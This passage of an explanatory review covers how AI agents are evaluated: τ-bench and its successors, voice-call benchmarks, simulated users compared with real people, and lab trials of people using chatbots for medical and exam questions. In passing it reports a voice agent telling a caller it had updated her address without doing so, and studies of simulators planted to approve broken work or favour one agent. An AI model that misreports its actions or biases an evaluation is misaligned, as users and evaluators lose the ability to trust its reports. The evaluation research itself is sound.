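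The shop is a weaker test of rule-following than this example suggests. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% at the airline but only from 61.2% to 56.8% in the shop. The agent and tasks were the same, so most of its success in the shop must have come from common sense. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might use the shop's policy more.

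The benchmark has also changed since 2024, so scores from 2024 and 2026 may come from different tasks and different simulated customers. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training models, uses a release of the successor, τ²-bench, with more than 75 fixes to the roughly 165 airline and shop tasks. It also uses Claude Opus 4.6 as the customer, while Yao and colleagues used GPT-4.

### Success on every attempt

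Two agents with the same average success rate can differ widely on pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. Suppose both average 75%, but agent A always solves the same three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B has a 75% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

| Agent | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| B | 75% | 32% | 10% |

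For agent B, pass^4 is 0.75 to the power of 4, or about 32%. An airline could find out which requests agent A can't handle and send them to a clerk, but agent B could fail on any request, including one it handled correctly yesterday. If a program can check each result before it takes effect, however, B is the better choice, because it will succeed at least once in four tries on 99.6% of tasks, while A will succeed on only 75% no matter how many times it tries.

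In τ-bench, however, pass^k also depends on the simulated user, whose replies vary from run to run. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by annotators of 100 airline conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. In 13 of them, the customer made a mistake that prevented the agent from completing the task, such as making a request that contradicted its own instructions. With this customer, even a perfect agent would succeed only about 87% of the time. If such mistakes were equally likely in every task, the agent's pass^4 would be 57%, and a reader might conclude that the agent was inconsistent.

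Better simulators can reduce this problem. *EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) divides the customer's role among three model-based components. One writes the reply, another sends it back if it breaks the script, and a third tracks what the agent has already done. With one underlying model, this raised the share of conversations without any violation from 89% to 98%, according to an automatic judge. However, a simulated user that follows its script perfectly may behave quite unlike a real customer.

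### A customer who also has to act

An agent can't solve some problems alone. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, a customer complains that she has no mobile data. The agent can change her account, but only she can turn off airplane mode on her simulated phone. She has 30 tools for checking the phone and changing its settings. Barres and colleagues generated the tasks by combining small faults, each with a function that causes it, steps that repair it and a check that the repair worked. The grader checks only the final state, such as whether the phone has a connection, so the agent can reach it by any route.

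They also ran the same telecom tasks without a customer, giving the agent the phone's tools as well as its own. The two setups differ in little besides the mode of interaction. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower with a customer than without one, and the rate for o4-mini, another OpenAI model, was 25 points lower. Testing only the setup in which the agent has every tool would not have revealed this drop.

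The loss may have causes other than having to guide someone. When the agent worked alone, it received a ticket that summarised the problem and defined success, whereas with a customer it had to find out the problem for itself. The simulated customer also made a mistake that ruined the task in 3 of the 50 telecom conversations that annotators read. If that rate is typical, such mistakes could account for up to 6 points of GPT-4.1's 18-point loss. Giving the agent the same ticket in both modes would show how much of the remaining loss comes from working through another person.

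Working with a customer also accounts for less than half of GPT-4.1's failures. The model solved 34% of the tasks with the customer, which implies about 52% alone, so it failed nearly half of them even when it controlled every tool. On longer tasks, the gap between the modes narrowed from 30–40 points to less than 20. With a customer, both models solved almost none of the tasks that needed more than seven actions. Their scores had little room to fall further, so the narrower gap doesn't show that customers matter less on longer tasks.

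The kind of customer may matter too. Agents did better with a patient office administrator than with a retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms. But Barres and colleagues randomly assigned each task only one personality, or none, so part of the difference could come from the tasks. Running the same tasks with both customers would show whether the customer makes a difference.

Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern for agents that watch short videos filmed from the user's point of view, for instance in a shop, and then carry out requests about what they have seen. The best of eight models succeeded on 41.6% of tasks in a "static" mode, 36.2% in ordinary dialogue with a simulated user and 27.0% in harder dialogue. These differences reflect the effect of the mode only to the extent that the three modes use the same tasks.

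### Messages that arrive while the agent works

At work, instructions often change after someone has started. *OSWorld 2.0* imitates this in ten of its 108 tasks by sending the agent an email or chat message partway through. In one purchasing task, a colleague writes to replace one of the rules while the agent is working on a different request. Later, the budget and the permitted suppliers change. The grader checks whether the final spreadsheet follows the latest instructions. Opus 4.7 preserved the spreadsheet's structure, unlike GPT-5.5, but missed a colleague's approval of one purchase. Because the messages arrive during the task instead of in the original request, the test can show whether the agent looks for new ones.

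Six tasks require the agent to ask the user for something, and at least one of them, the expense claim, is also among the ten with changing conditions. A simulated user knows a few relevant facts and reveals them only when asked. In a task about a visa document, weaker agents submitted an incomplete application instead of asking for the missing financial evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and judges the open-ended parts of the results, although it is also one of the agents being compared. The designers tested the judge's instructions on examples with known answers, which reduces but may not remove the risk that the model favours its own style of work.

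The amount by which message timing lowers an agent's score is hard to estimate. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had partial scores of about 45% and 46% on the ten tasks with changing conditions, not far below their averages of about 49% over all tasks. But those ten tasks may be harder or easier for other reasons. An evaluator could isolate the effect by running each task twice, once with the message in the inbox from the start and once with it arriving halfway through.

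Robots can be interrupted while they are moving. *HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated humanoid robot with a simulated user who may, for example, change the destination while the robot is walking there. The robot has to stop, keep any progress that is still useful and plan a new route. A separate program judges whether the robot succeeded, using the conversation, the movements and the final scene but no information about which agent was tested. Across 164 cases, the agent's success rate was 84.8% with one model and 91.5% with another. On a physical robot it completed 63.3% of full tasks, but Chen and colleagues don't claim that success in the simulation carries over to the physical robot.

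### Other agents in a market or a team

The customer in τ²-bench is also a language model with tools, so in a sense the test involves two agents. Barres and colleagues point out that they evaluate only the one serving the customer. The customer follows a script, doesn't have to work out a solution and has no goals beyond the script.

This changes if the traveller sends her own agent to bargain with several airlines. Her agent bargains for a low fare, each airline's agent bargains for a high one, and no script sets the correct price. An airline agent that does well against a buyer who accepts the first offer may do badly against one who waits. To compare airline agents fairly, an evaluator would have to run them all against the same buyers, and the result would hold only for buyers like those. The evaluator would also have to define success, because the airline's revenue, the traveller's savings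 and the number of completed sales could each rank a different agent first.

Agents in a team share a goal but can still fail to coordinate. Two agents might both cancel a booking, or each might leave it to the other to tell the traveller about the cancellation. A test of one agent with a cooperative simulated user can't show such failures. But testing the whole team makes it harder to tell which agent caused a failure, so an evaluator would want to replace one agent at a time.

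### Speech in real time

On the phone, an agent has to decide when to speak as well as what to say. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania et al., 2026) turns 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench into phone calls. It divides each call into slices of a fifth of a second, and both sides can speak in any slice. The simulated caller has a synthetic voice and can interrupt, cough or say "hold on" to someone else in the room. Grading works as in the text version, except that a language model checks whether the agent told the caller what she needed to know.

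GPT-5 solved 85% of the tasks in text. Three voice models, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, solved between 31% and 51% when callers had American accents, didn't interrupt and called from quiet rooms. Speech may explain only part of this gap, because the voice models are different models from GPT-5, which can reason for as long as it needs before it replies. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason in this way, solved 54% in text, only 3 points more than the best voice model. The figures are still useful to an airline choosing between a chat service and a phone line. To measure the effect of speech itself, an evaluator would have to test the same model in both modes, perhaps by transcribing the caller's words for a text model and reading its answers aloud. Ray and colleagues propose adding systems of this kind.

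Ray and colleagues kept each model and the tasks the same when they compared quiet calls with realistic ones. The realistic calls added various accents, background noise and interruptions, and the success rate fell from 31% to 26% for Google's model, from 49% to 35% for OpenAI's and from 51% to 38% for xAI's. On the shop tasks, they also added each difficulty separately. Accents lowered the success rate by 10 points on average, interruptions and other sounds from the caller by 7, and noise by 4.

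The averages hide large differences between models. Accents lowered the score of xAI's model by 18 points and that of Google's by only 1, so an airline with customers from many countries might choose a different model from one whose callers all have American accents. Ray and colleagues treat these results as indicative only, because the accents come from synthetic voices. xAI's model scored 4 points higher with interruptions than without them, probably by chance, which is a reason not to read much into the smaller differences.

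Many calls failed before the agent could do anything useful because it misheard the caller's name or email address, even when she spelled it letter by letter. In one call, an agent told the customer it had updated her address but never used the tool to do so. A text test can also expose this kind of false claim, but it can't expose bad timing. OpenAI's model responded to nearly every turn, but it correctly ignored only 6% of the coughs, murmurs of agreement and remarks to other people. xAI's model interrupted callers nearly once per turn. The database check doesn't measure timing, so an agent could get full marks for a call that many customers would have ended early.

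*DuplexWorld* (August 2026), a voice benchmark, extends this approach to six simulated worlds and uses pass^k to measure whether agents succeed every time. Neither it nor τ-Voice uses recordings of real people. In τ-Voice, the caller receives the agent's words as text and doesn't hear them. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that this simulated caller is more patient than real callers and never forgets anything.

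## Simulated users compared with real people

Two papers from 2026 tested how well the simulated customer in τ-bench represents real customers by giving its script to people. *Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, used 18 of the shop tasks and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, used all 165 shop and airline tasks and 451 people in the United States.

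### Calibration at six levels of difficulty

Seshadri and colleagues first measured how much the choice of simulator matters. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and on 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Each figure averages three runs with a standard deviation of more than 3 points, so the true difference could be well under 9 points. Sonnet 4.5 is also newer than the benchmark and may have been trained on the tasks. Even so, if two papers used different simulators, a reader comparing their agents' scores could wrongly credit an agent for a difference the simulator caused.

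To choose tasks for the human participants, the researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They grouped the tasks into six levels of difficulty by how many times the agent succeeded, from zero to five, and took three tasks from each level. Each participant then did four of the 18 tasks by chatting with the GPT-4o agent, and the usual program graded the result. With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. With the simulated customer, it succeeded 50.0% of the time on the same tasks, but only because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks at each level from 0% to 100%.

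The comparison at each level is more informative. Seshadri and colleagues summarise it in a calibration error:

ECE = w1·|h1 − s1| + w2·|h2 − s2| + … + w6·|h6 − s6|

Here s is the agent's success rate with the simulated customer at one level, h is its success rate with people at that level, and w is the level's share of the human conversations. If the two success rates matched at every level, the error would be 0. For US participants it was 15.1 points. The table shows the calculation for two of the six levels, assuming equal weights.

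| Level | Simulated customer | US participants | Gap | Contribution (gap ÷ 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0% | 30.8% | 30.8 | 5.1 |
| Moderate | 60% | 39.0% | 21.0 | 3.5 |

These two levels account for more than half of the 15.1 points. The gap at the other four averages about 10 points. Since the overall average was 4.8 points lower with people, nearly all of those remaining gaps must come from the simulated customer overstating success, although it understated success on the hardest tasks.

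Part of the understatement is probably due to chance. A task that succeeds 31% of the time with the simulated customer will fail five times in a row in about 16% of cases, and would be counted as impossible. If true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a task with no successes in five runs would have an expected true success rate of about 14%, and one with three successes about 57%. On that rough assumption, chance explains almost half of the gap on the hardest tasks but only 3 of the 21 points on the moderate ones. However, the moderate level has only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of its gap.

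### Which people, and whose mistakes

The US average combines the agent's 50.6% success rate in conversations with white participants who mostly speak Standard American English and its 39.4% rate with Black participants who mostly speak African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Since race and dialect always went together in this sample, the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

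The simulated average of 50.0% is close to the first group's 50.6% because gaps in opposite directions cancelled out, but the calibration error for that group was 11.7 points. The error for the second group was 20.3 points. A shop that relied on the simulated customer would therefore get the least accurate picture of how its agent performs for the customers it serves worst.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulated customer. In the conversations with people, they attributed 62.2% of the failures to the customer alone and 24.5% to the agent alone. With the simulator, the shares were 40.0% and 48.9%. Overall, roughly 55% of conversations with people and 50% of those with the simulator failed, which suggests that the agent alone caused about 13% of all conversations with people to fail and 24% of those with the simulator.

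Some failures with human participants occur because playing a role is hard, and would not happen in a real shop. This complicates the claim that simulated customers are too easy. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, but only the thermostat if no replacement keyboard meets three conditions. A participant who overlooks a condition and accepts another keyboard fails the task. A real customer can misunderstand the agent or give the wrong order number, but she would not make this mistake because she isn't working from a script.

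### The User-Sim Index

The Carnegie Mellon researchers tested 31 simulators and used GPT-5.2, a newer model, as the agent. Three separate groups of people each did every task once, for 495 conversations in all, and the agent succeeded in 63.6% of them. It succeeded more often when most general-purpose models played the customer, at rates of up to 77.8%. It succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour than with people, which *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* attributes to those models' difficulty in following complicated scripts.

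The researchers combined six comparisons with people into the User-Sim Index (USI). Four of them concern behaviour. For each measured habit, such as the share of polite messages, M is the simulator's value and H is the human one, and the score is

100 · 2·min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of about 48. It wrote very short messages, of three words or fewer, 1.0% of the time, against 29.0% for people, which gives about 7. The average over the habits in each of four categories gives D1 to D4. The fifth component comes from the calibration error, here written as a fraction, and the sixth, Eval, measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The index is their average:

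USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100·(1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6.

The table shows the components for DeepSeek-V3.1, the simulator with the highest index. The scores for people come from comparing the three groups of participants with one another.

| Component | What it compares | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style (D1) | length, politeness, punctuation | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern (D2) | how much detail users give, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
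| Clarification (D3) | doubt, certainty and questions | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Error reaction (D4) | frustration, accusations, changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Task outcome | 100·(1 − calibration error) | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent (Eval) | answers to a survey after the task | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **Index** | average of the six | **76.0** | **92.7** |

In one shop task, for example, the customer wants to return an air purifier. A human participant gave only a name and postcode, hit an error, tried again with a user ID and wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, in the same role, answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number and thanked the agent. The participant needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three. When something went wrong, simulated customers also tended to apologise or suggest another way forward, while people became blunt or complained. An agent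 tested only on simulated customers therefore rarely has to handle missing information or impatience.

The behavioural scores depend on crude word matching. The word "instead" counts as a change of plan even if the customer wants the red suitcase instead of the blue one. The measure of error reactions also includes messages that don't follow an error, which the researchers acknowledge.

The index is also a poor guide for predicting success rates alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as the average between groups of people, but its index was only 60.3 because it didn't write or react like a person. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best index, despite a larger calibration error of 0.119. An airline should look at the calibration error to predict how often its agent will succeed, and at the simulated users' behaviour to learn how the agent copes with curt customers.

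### Success according to the grader and the user

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed the task and rated it on other qualities, such as efficiency, smoothness and whether they would use it again. Their answers were only weakly related to the automatic grade. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations graded as failures to be successful, and 33% of those graded as passes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of the other qualities were almost the same for passed and failed conversations.

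The grader may be right in some of these cases. An agent that grants a refund against the shop's policy may please the customer but not the shop. When participants said that policy had prevented a task, the grader gave full marks in 81% of cases, presumably because refusing was correct. Users also can't always check what happened in the database. But the results show that the grade is a very poor guide to how customers experience the service, which a shop also needs to know.

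The simulated customer's own ratings didn't fill this gap. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, its scores for how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the scale. It also gave higher scores than people did for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ones for whether the agent had completed the task.

### Whether simulated users are too easy

The two studies seem to disagree. One reports that simulators overstate success, and the other reports that they understate it on the hardest tasks. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

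| | *Lost in Simulation* | *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with people | 18 from the shop, equally many per level | all 165, shop and airline |
| Participants | nine groups in four countries, mostly about 40 each | 451 in the United States |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Simulators compared with people | GPT-4o | 31 models |
| Basis of difficulty levels | five runs with the same simulator | average success across all simulators |

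Most of the disagreement between the two studies disappears when one compares their averages, because simulated customers were too easy overall in both. The mix of tasks explains much of the remaining disagreement. The simulated customer never succeeded on a sixth of the tasks in the balanced sample. Such tasks must make up a smaller share of the full set of shop tasks, because GPT-4o succeeded on 67.8% of that set with itself as the customer. Understated success on the hardest tasks therefore affects the full set's average less.

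The results also depend on how the researchers formed the levels. With five runs of one simulator, some tasks will fall in the lowest level through bad luck and look easier when people try them. Averaging over 31 simulators makes this much less likely. However, the calibration error in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* uses absolute differences, so it can't show whether success on the hardest tasks was too low in that study too.

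Both sets of results could arise if simulators exaggerate the difference between hard and easy tasks. This may happen because a simulator handles a task in much the same way every time, so it nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, while people try different approaches. If this is right, an airline can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the correction depends on how many hard requests the airline gets.

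### Paid role-players and older agents

The participants in both studies were paid to play a role. Customers with a real need might try harder to correct the agent's mistakes or give up sooner. In the Carnegie Mellon study, a language model screened the conversations and removed those in which participants seemed to play their role carelessly. This makes the human data cleaner, but when the model was checked on 51 conversations labelled by a researcher, it rejected 6 of the 40 good ones. It may have removed some odd behaviour that real customers also show.

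The choice of agents also limits the conclusions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-5.2 also has successors. A better agent might handle vague requests well and so narrow the gap between people and simulators, or it might solve everything that a cooperative customer asks and widen the gap. The Carnegie Mellon researchers repeated part of their test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and five simulators ranked in roughly the same order on the index. The repeat included no new conversations with people, so it shows little about how people would behave with another agent. The results also may not hold for simulated users in other roles, such as patients.

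More importantly, each study tested only one agent with people, so neither can show whether simulated customers rank agents in the right order. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking stays the same.

### Attempts to improve the simulator

The easiest way to improve a simulated user is to write a better prompt. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite, its calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Eleven of the 18 tasks also moved to a different level of difficulty. They take this as a sign that the prompt matters, but the movement may be due to chance alone. If success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, about 11 of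 18 tasks would change level on a second set of five runs with the same prompt.

A more ambitious prompt in the Carnegie Mellon study instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The model became less polite, as intended, but it expressed doubt roughly twice as often as people did. Over 50 tasks, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

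*SAGE* (Shea, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulator more knowledge. Each simulated customer has a profile like one a marketing department might write, along with the company's product catalogue and answers to common questions. With both the profile and the company information, the simulator found 33% more distinct errors in a sales agent, and 25% more in a shopping agent, than the better of two versions that each lacked one of them. Raters scored how human the messages seemed on a scale from 1 to 3, giving the simulator's messages 2.58 and people's messages 2.90.

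The sales agent's conversations with SAGE revealed an average of 38.6 distinct errors, compared with 14.0 in its conversations with people. SAGE is therefore useful for finding faults to fix, but its error count is not an estimate of how many errors customers will encounter. A language model compiled the lists of errors, and in a check, about a quarter of its entries didn't match those of human experts.

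*VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) lets the simulated customer use both web pages and direct calls to programs. In a test of an education company's support agent, this mixed version found 34 distinct failures, while a web-only version found 24. An example from a shop suggests why. The web-only simulator had to look up its order on the website, and it volunteered other account details it found there, which helped the agent. The mixed version gave only the order number, and the agent failed to find the order. Lu and colleagues also check whether the simulator stays consistent with its goal, profile and knowledge, but this shows only that it follows its instructions. Some of the researchers behind SAGE and VISTA work at Arklex.ai, the company that publishes the code.

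Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, treat the simulated customer as a measuring instrument. At Meta, a simulator has to pass checks before anyone uses its conversations to judge an agent. It must keep to the customer's original purpose and character, write understandable messages and behave stably. They also give a formula for the errors of an automatic judge. Suppose an agent truly succeeds in a share p of conversations, and the judge approves a share T of the successes and a share F of the failures. The expected approval rate is

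F + (T − F)·p.

If T is 90% and F is 20% for every agent, a true lead of 10 points will appear as 7, but the better agent will still score higher. If the errors differ between agents, the worse agent could score higher.

### A simulator that favours one agent

Suppose two agents both succeed 60% of the time, and a simulated user rates their work. The user approves 90% of each agent's successes, but approves 20% of one agent's failures and 40% of the other's. The agents' approval rates will be 62% and 70%, so the second will seem 8 points better. τ-bench limits this problem by using a program to check the database, but a biased simulated customer could still give one agent more help.

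Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether existing checks could detect such a bias. They took real sessions in which people had worked with agents on web apps, designs and similar work, and had a simulator play each person with a new agent. They planted ten faults in the simulator, such as pursuing a different goal, stopping early, approving broken work or excusing one agent's mistakes. Checks from two earlier projects, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, each caught six of the faults, and those from VISTA caught five, but none caught the simulator excusing one agent's mistakes. These checks mostly examine whether the simulated user sounds human and sticks to its goal, and a simulated user can do both while favouring one agent.

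The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index was tested on pairs of conversation sets, one normal and one in which every conversation with the favoured agents was biased. It scored the normal set higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. VISTA's checks did worse than guessing on a different fault, almost always scoring simulators higher when they approved broken work.

Zhou and colleagues propose their own set of checks, which caught all ten faults. They chose both the faults and the checks, which makes this result less impressive. The check that caught the favouritism compares the simulator's ranking of agents with a ranking from real users, so it requires some of the human data that simulators are supposed to replace. It also can't detect a bias towards a new agent that no real users have tried.

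Zhou and colleagues also tested whether simulators rank agents in the same order as real users do. They had six simulators replay 351 real sessions and ranked nine agents by how satisfied the simulated users seemed. They then compared these rankings with one based on about 1,000 other real sessions per agent, in which people were working on their own projects. The simulator from SimulatorArena matched the order from the real sessions for about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents. One based on Claude Sonnet 5 matched about 26, although it behaved more like real users on the other measures. The same language model judged satisfaction in the real and simulated sessions, so some of the agreement may come from its biases. A buyer choosing between two similar agents would still need to try both with people, because even the best simulator got about one pair in six wrong.

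## Laboratory studies of people using AI

When people play the customer in τ-bench, the grader still scores the agent. Most laboratory studies score the person instead. Researchers recruit people, set them a task, let some of them use an AI system, and grade what each person hands in. Let A be the success rate of the system alone, N the success rate of people without it, and W the success rate of people with it. The studies then look at one or both of these differences:

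uplift = W − N

interaction loss = A − W

Uplift shows whether the system helps people. Interaction loss is how much worse people do with the system than the system does by itself, so it is negative if they do better. A benchmark measures only how well the system does by itself. A system that is right 95% of the time on a benchmark can still give no uplift if people leave out information it needs or ignore its answers.

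Uplift also depends on what people without the system are allowed to use instead, because people may do better with a chatbot than from memory alone but no better than with a search engine. W − N measures the system's effect only if researchers assign access to it at random, since people who choose to use a chatbot may differ from those who don't.

### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured both differences in a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three groups each chatted with a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3, and Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

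Participants each worked through up to two of ten scenarios. In one, the participant played a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, participants chose one of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind that choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right response to each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition from these doctors' combined list. Each group supplied 600 answers.

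On their own, the models chose the right response in 56.3% of cases on average and named a relevant condition in 94.9%. People who used the models chose the right response in less than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. They named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. This implies that the control group named a relevant condition in at most about 48% of cases.

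So the uplift was about zero on one measure and negative on the other. Chance is unlikely to explain the negative result, because the 95% confidence interval for the 1.76 runs from 1.45 to 2.13. Dropouts are also unlikely to explain it, because the 101 people who left after being assigned to a group were spread across the groups, with between 20 and 30 from each. But the control group could use the whole internet, so the trial shows that these chatbots were no better than people's usual sources, but not whether they were better than no source at all.

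### Where the conversations lost information

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which splits the interaction loss into two steps.

| Model | Names a relevant condition when alone | Mentions one in conversation with a participant | Participant names one at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
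| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The first loss, of 18 to 32 points, occurs because the model gets the participant's description of the case instead of the doctors' full text. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

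The models made mistakes of their own. In one conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, though only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told one participant to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

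The second loss occurs after the model has mentioned a correct condition, and it is at least 31 points for every model. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants finally named, 38.7% were relevant, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

Part of this loss comes from the scoring rule. One match is enough and wrong guesses aren't penalized, so a longer list is more likely to succeed, but participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. A participant who considered three suggestions and kept the most plausible one could score lower than one who copied all three. The choice of response doesn't have this problem, because everyone gives exactly one answer. On that measure, the interaction loss averaged about 12 points or slightly more,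 and for Llama 3 it was too small to rule out chance. This smaller loss probably reflects the gap between people's decisions and the models' better than the drop from 95% to under 35% does.

### What an exam and simulated patients would have predicted

Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have revealed these problems. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the matching questions with its users' two scores. The MedQA score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

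The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results across scenarios, so they didn't predict which scenarios people would find difficult. This is weaker evidence against the exam than the size of the gap, because one scenario had only 6 matching questions and another only 10, which makes those scores very imprecise. Whether the exam would rank models correctly is a separate question, and it can't be answered from this trial because there were three models and their users had similar results.

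In the other test, GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, ten for each combination of scenario and model. These simulated patients chose the right response in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, much better than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right response or none did. Results with people varied much more. Simulated customers in τ-bench may exaggerate the difference between easy and hard tasks in the same way.

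The simulated patients' choices of response were somewhat predictive of people's choices. According to a fitted line, people using GPT-4o chose correctly about 33 percentage points (±25) more often in scenarios where the simulated patients always succeeded than in those where they always failed. For naming conditions, the simulated and human results had no relationship.

None of the participants was ill, which could bias the results in either direction. Someone with a real pain knows where it hurts, but may be frightened or confused. The models date from 2024, and a newer one that asks about missing symptoms, as a doctor would, might avoid much of the first loss. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether the people using them will do better too.

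### Benchmark questions as conversations

The comparison with MedQA changes the questions as well as the mode of interaction. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) kept the questions the same. They took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU and had online workers answer them with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In the main study, each worker answered three questions alone and nine with the chatbot, and earned $5 plus 10 cents per correct answer. Some used the chatbot immediately, while others first tried each question themselves. The full dataset has 7,336 conversations.

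Even when a model was tested alone, its score depended on how it had to answer. When it had to reply with a single letter, as several leaderboards require, its score differed from that of people using it by 21 points on average. When it could reply freely and a second model extracted the answer, the difference was 10 points. About half of the apparent gap therefore came from the answer format, which a benchmark designer could change without recruiting participants.

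GPT-4o's lead over Llama changed more. With free replies, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher when each model was tested alone. When people used the models, its lead was 9 points among those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who first tried the question themselves. In the formula for comparing two agents, GPT-4o's gap was therefore 16 to 20 points larger than Llama's. The benchmark still ranked the better model first, but a company relying on it to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one would have badly overestimated how much more the expensive one would help its users.

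GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank when people used the models, because people with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. People with Llama did worse than Llama alone on 39% and better on 44%.

To find out why, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the conversations. Only 34% went as a benchmark assumes, with the user copying the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer. More than 300 conversations ended with a wrong answer although GPT-4o alone had got the question right in all 50 tries. The model gave the user the right answer in just 36% of these. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%, often because the user had asked a related question or left out something that a mathematics problem needed. Most of the loss of accuracy in these conversations came before the model had given a correct answer, whereas in the medical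 trial most of it came afterwards. A likely reason is that copying the letter of an answer takes less judgement than choosing among possible illnesses.

People still did better with the chatbot than without it. With its help, they corrected 54% of the answers they had first got wrong, but changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. If these rates applied to everyone, someone who gets half the questions right alone would get 72% right with the chatbot, and someone who gets more than about 84% right alone would do worse with it. Strong users are probably better at noticing the chatbot's mistakes than this calculation assumes, but it shows why results from beginners may not apply to experts.

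Chang and colleagues also trained a simulated user on the conversations for 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The table shows how strongly several predictions of people's success on each question correlated with their actual success.

| Basis of the prediction | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, free reply | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
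| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated user predicted people's results less well than the model's own score did. Training it on real conversations corrected this, but for Llama the trained simulated user was only slightly better than none.

### A biology trial with nine successes

Language models do well on written biology tests, which has led to concern that they could help unskilled people acquire dangerous skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices with practical work in a laboratory, whereas medical scenarios and MMLU questions end with an answer on a screen.

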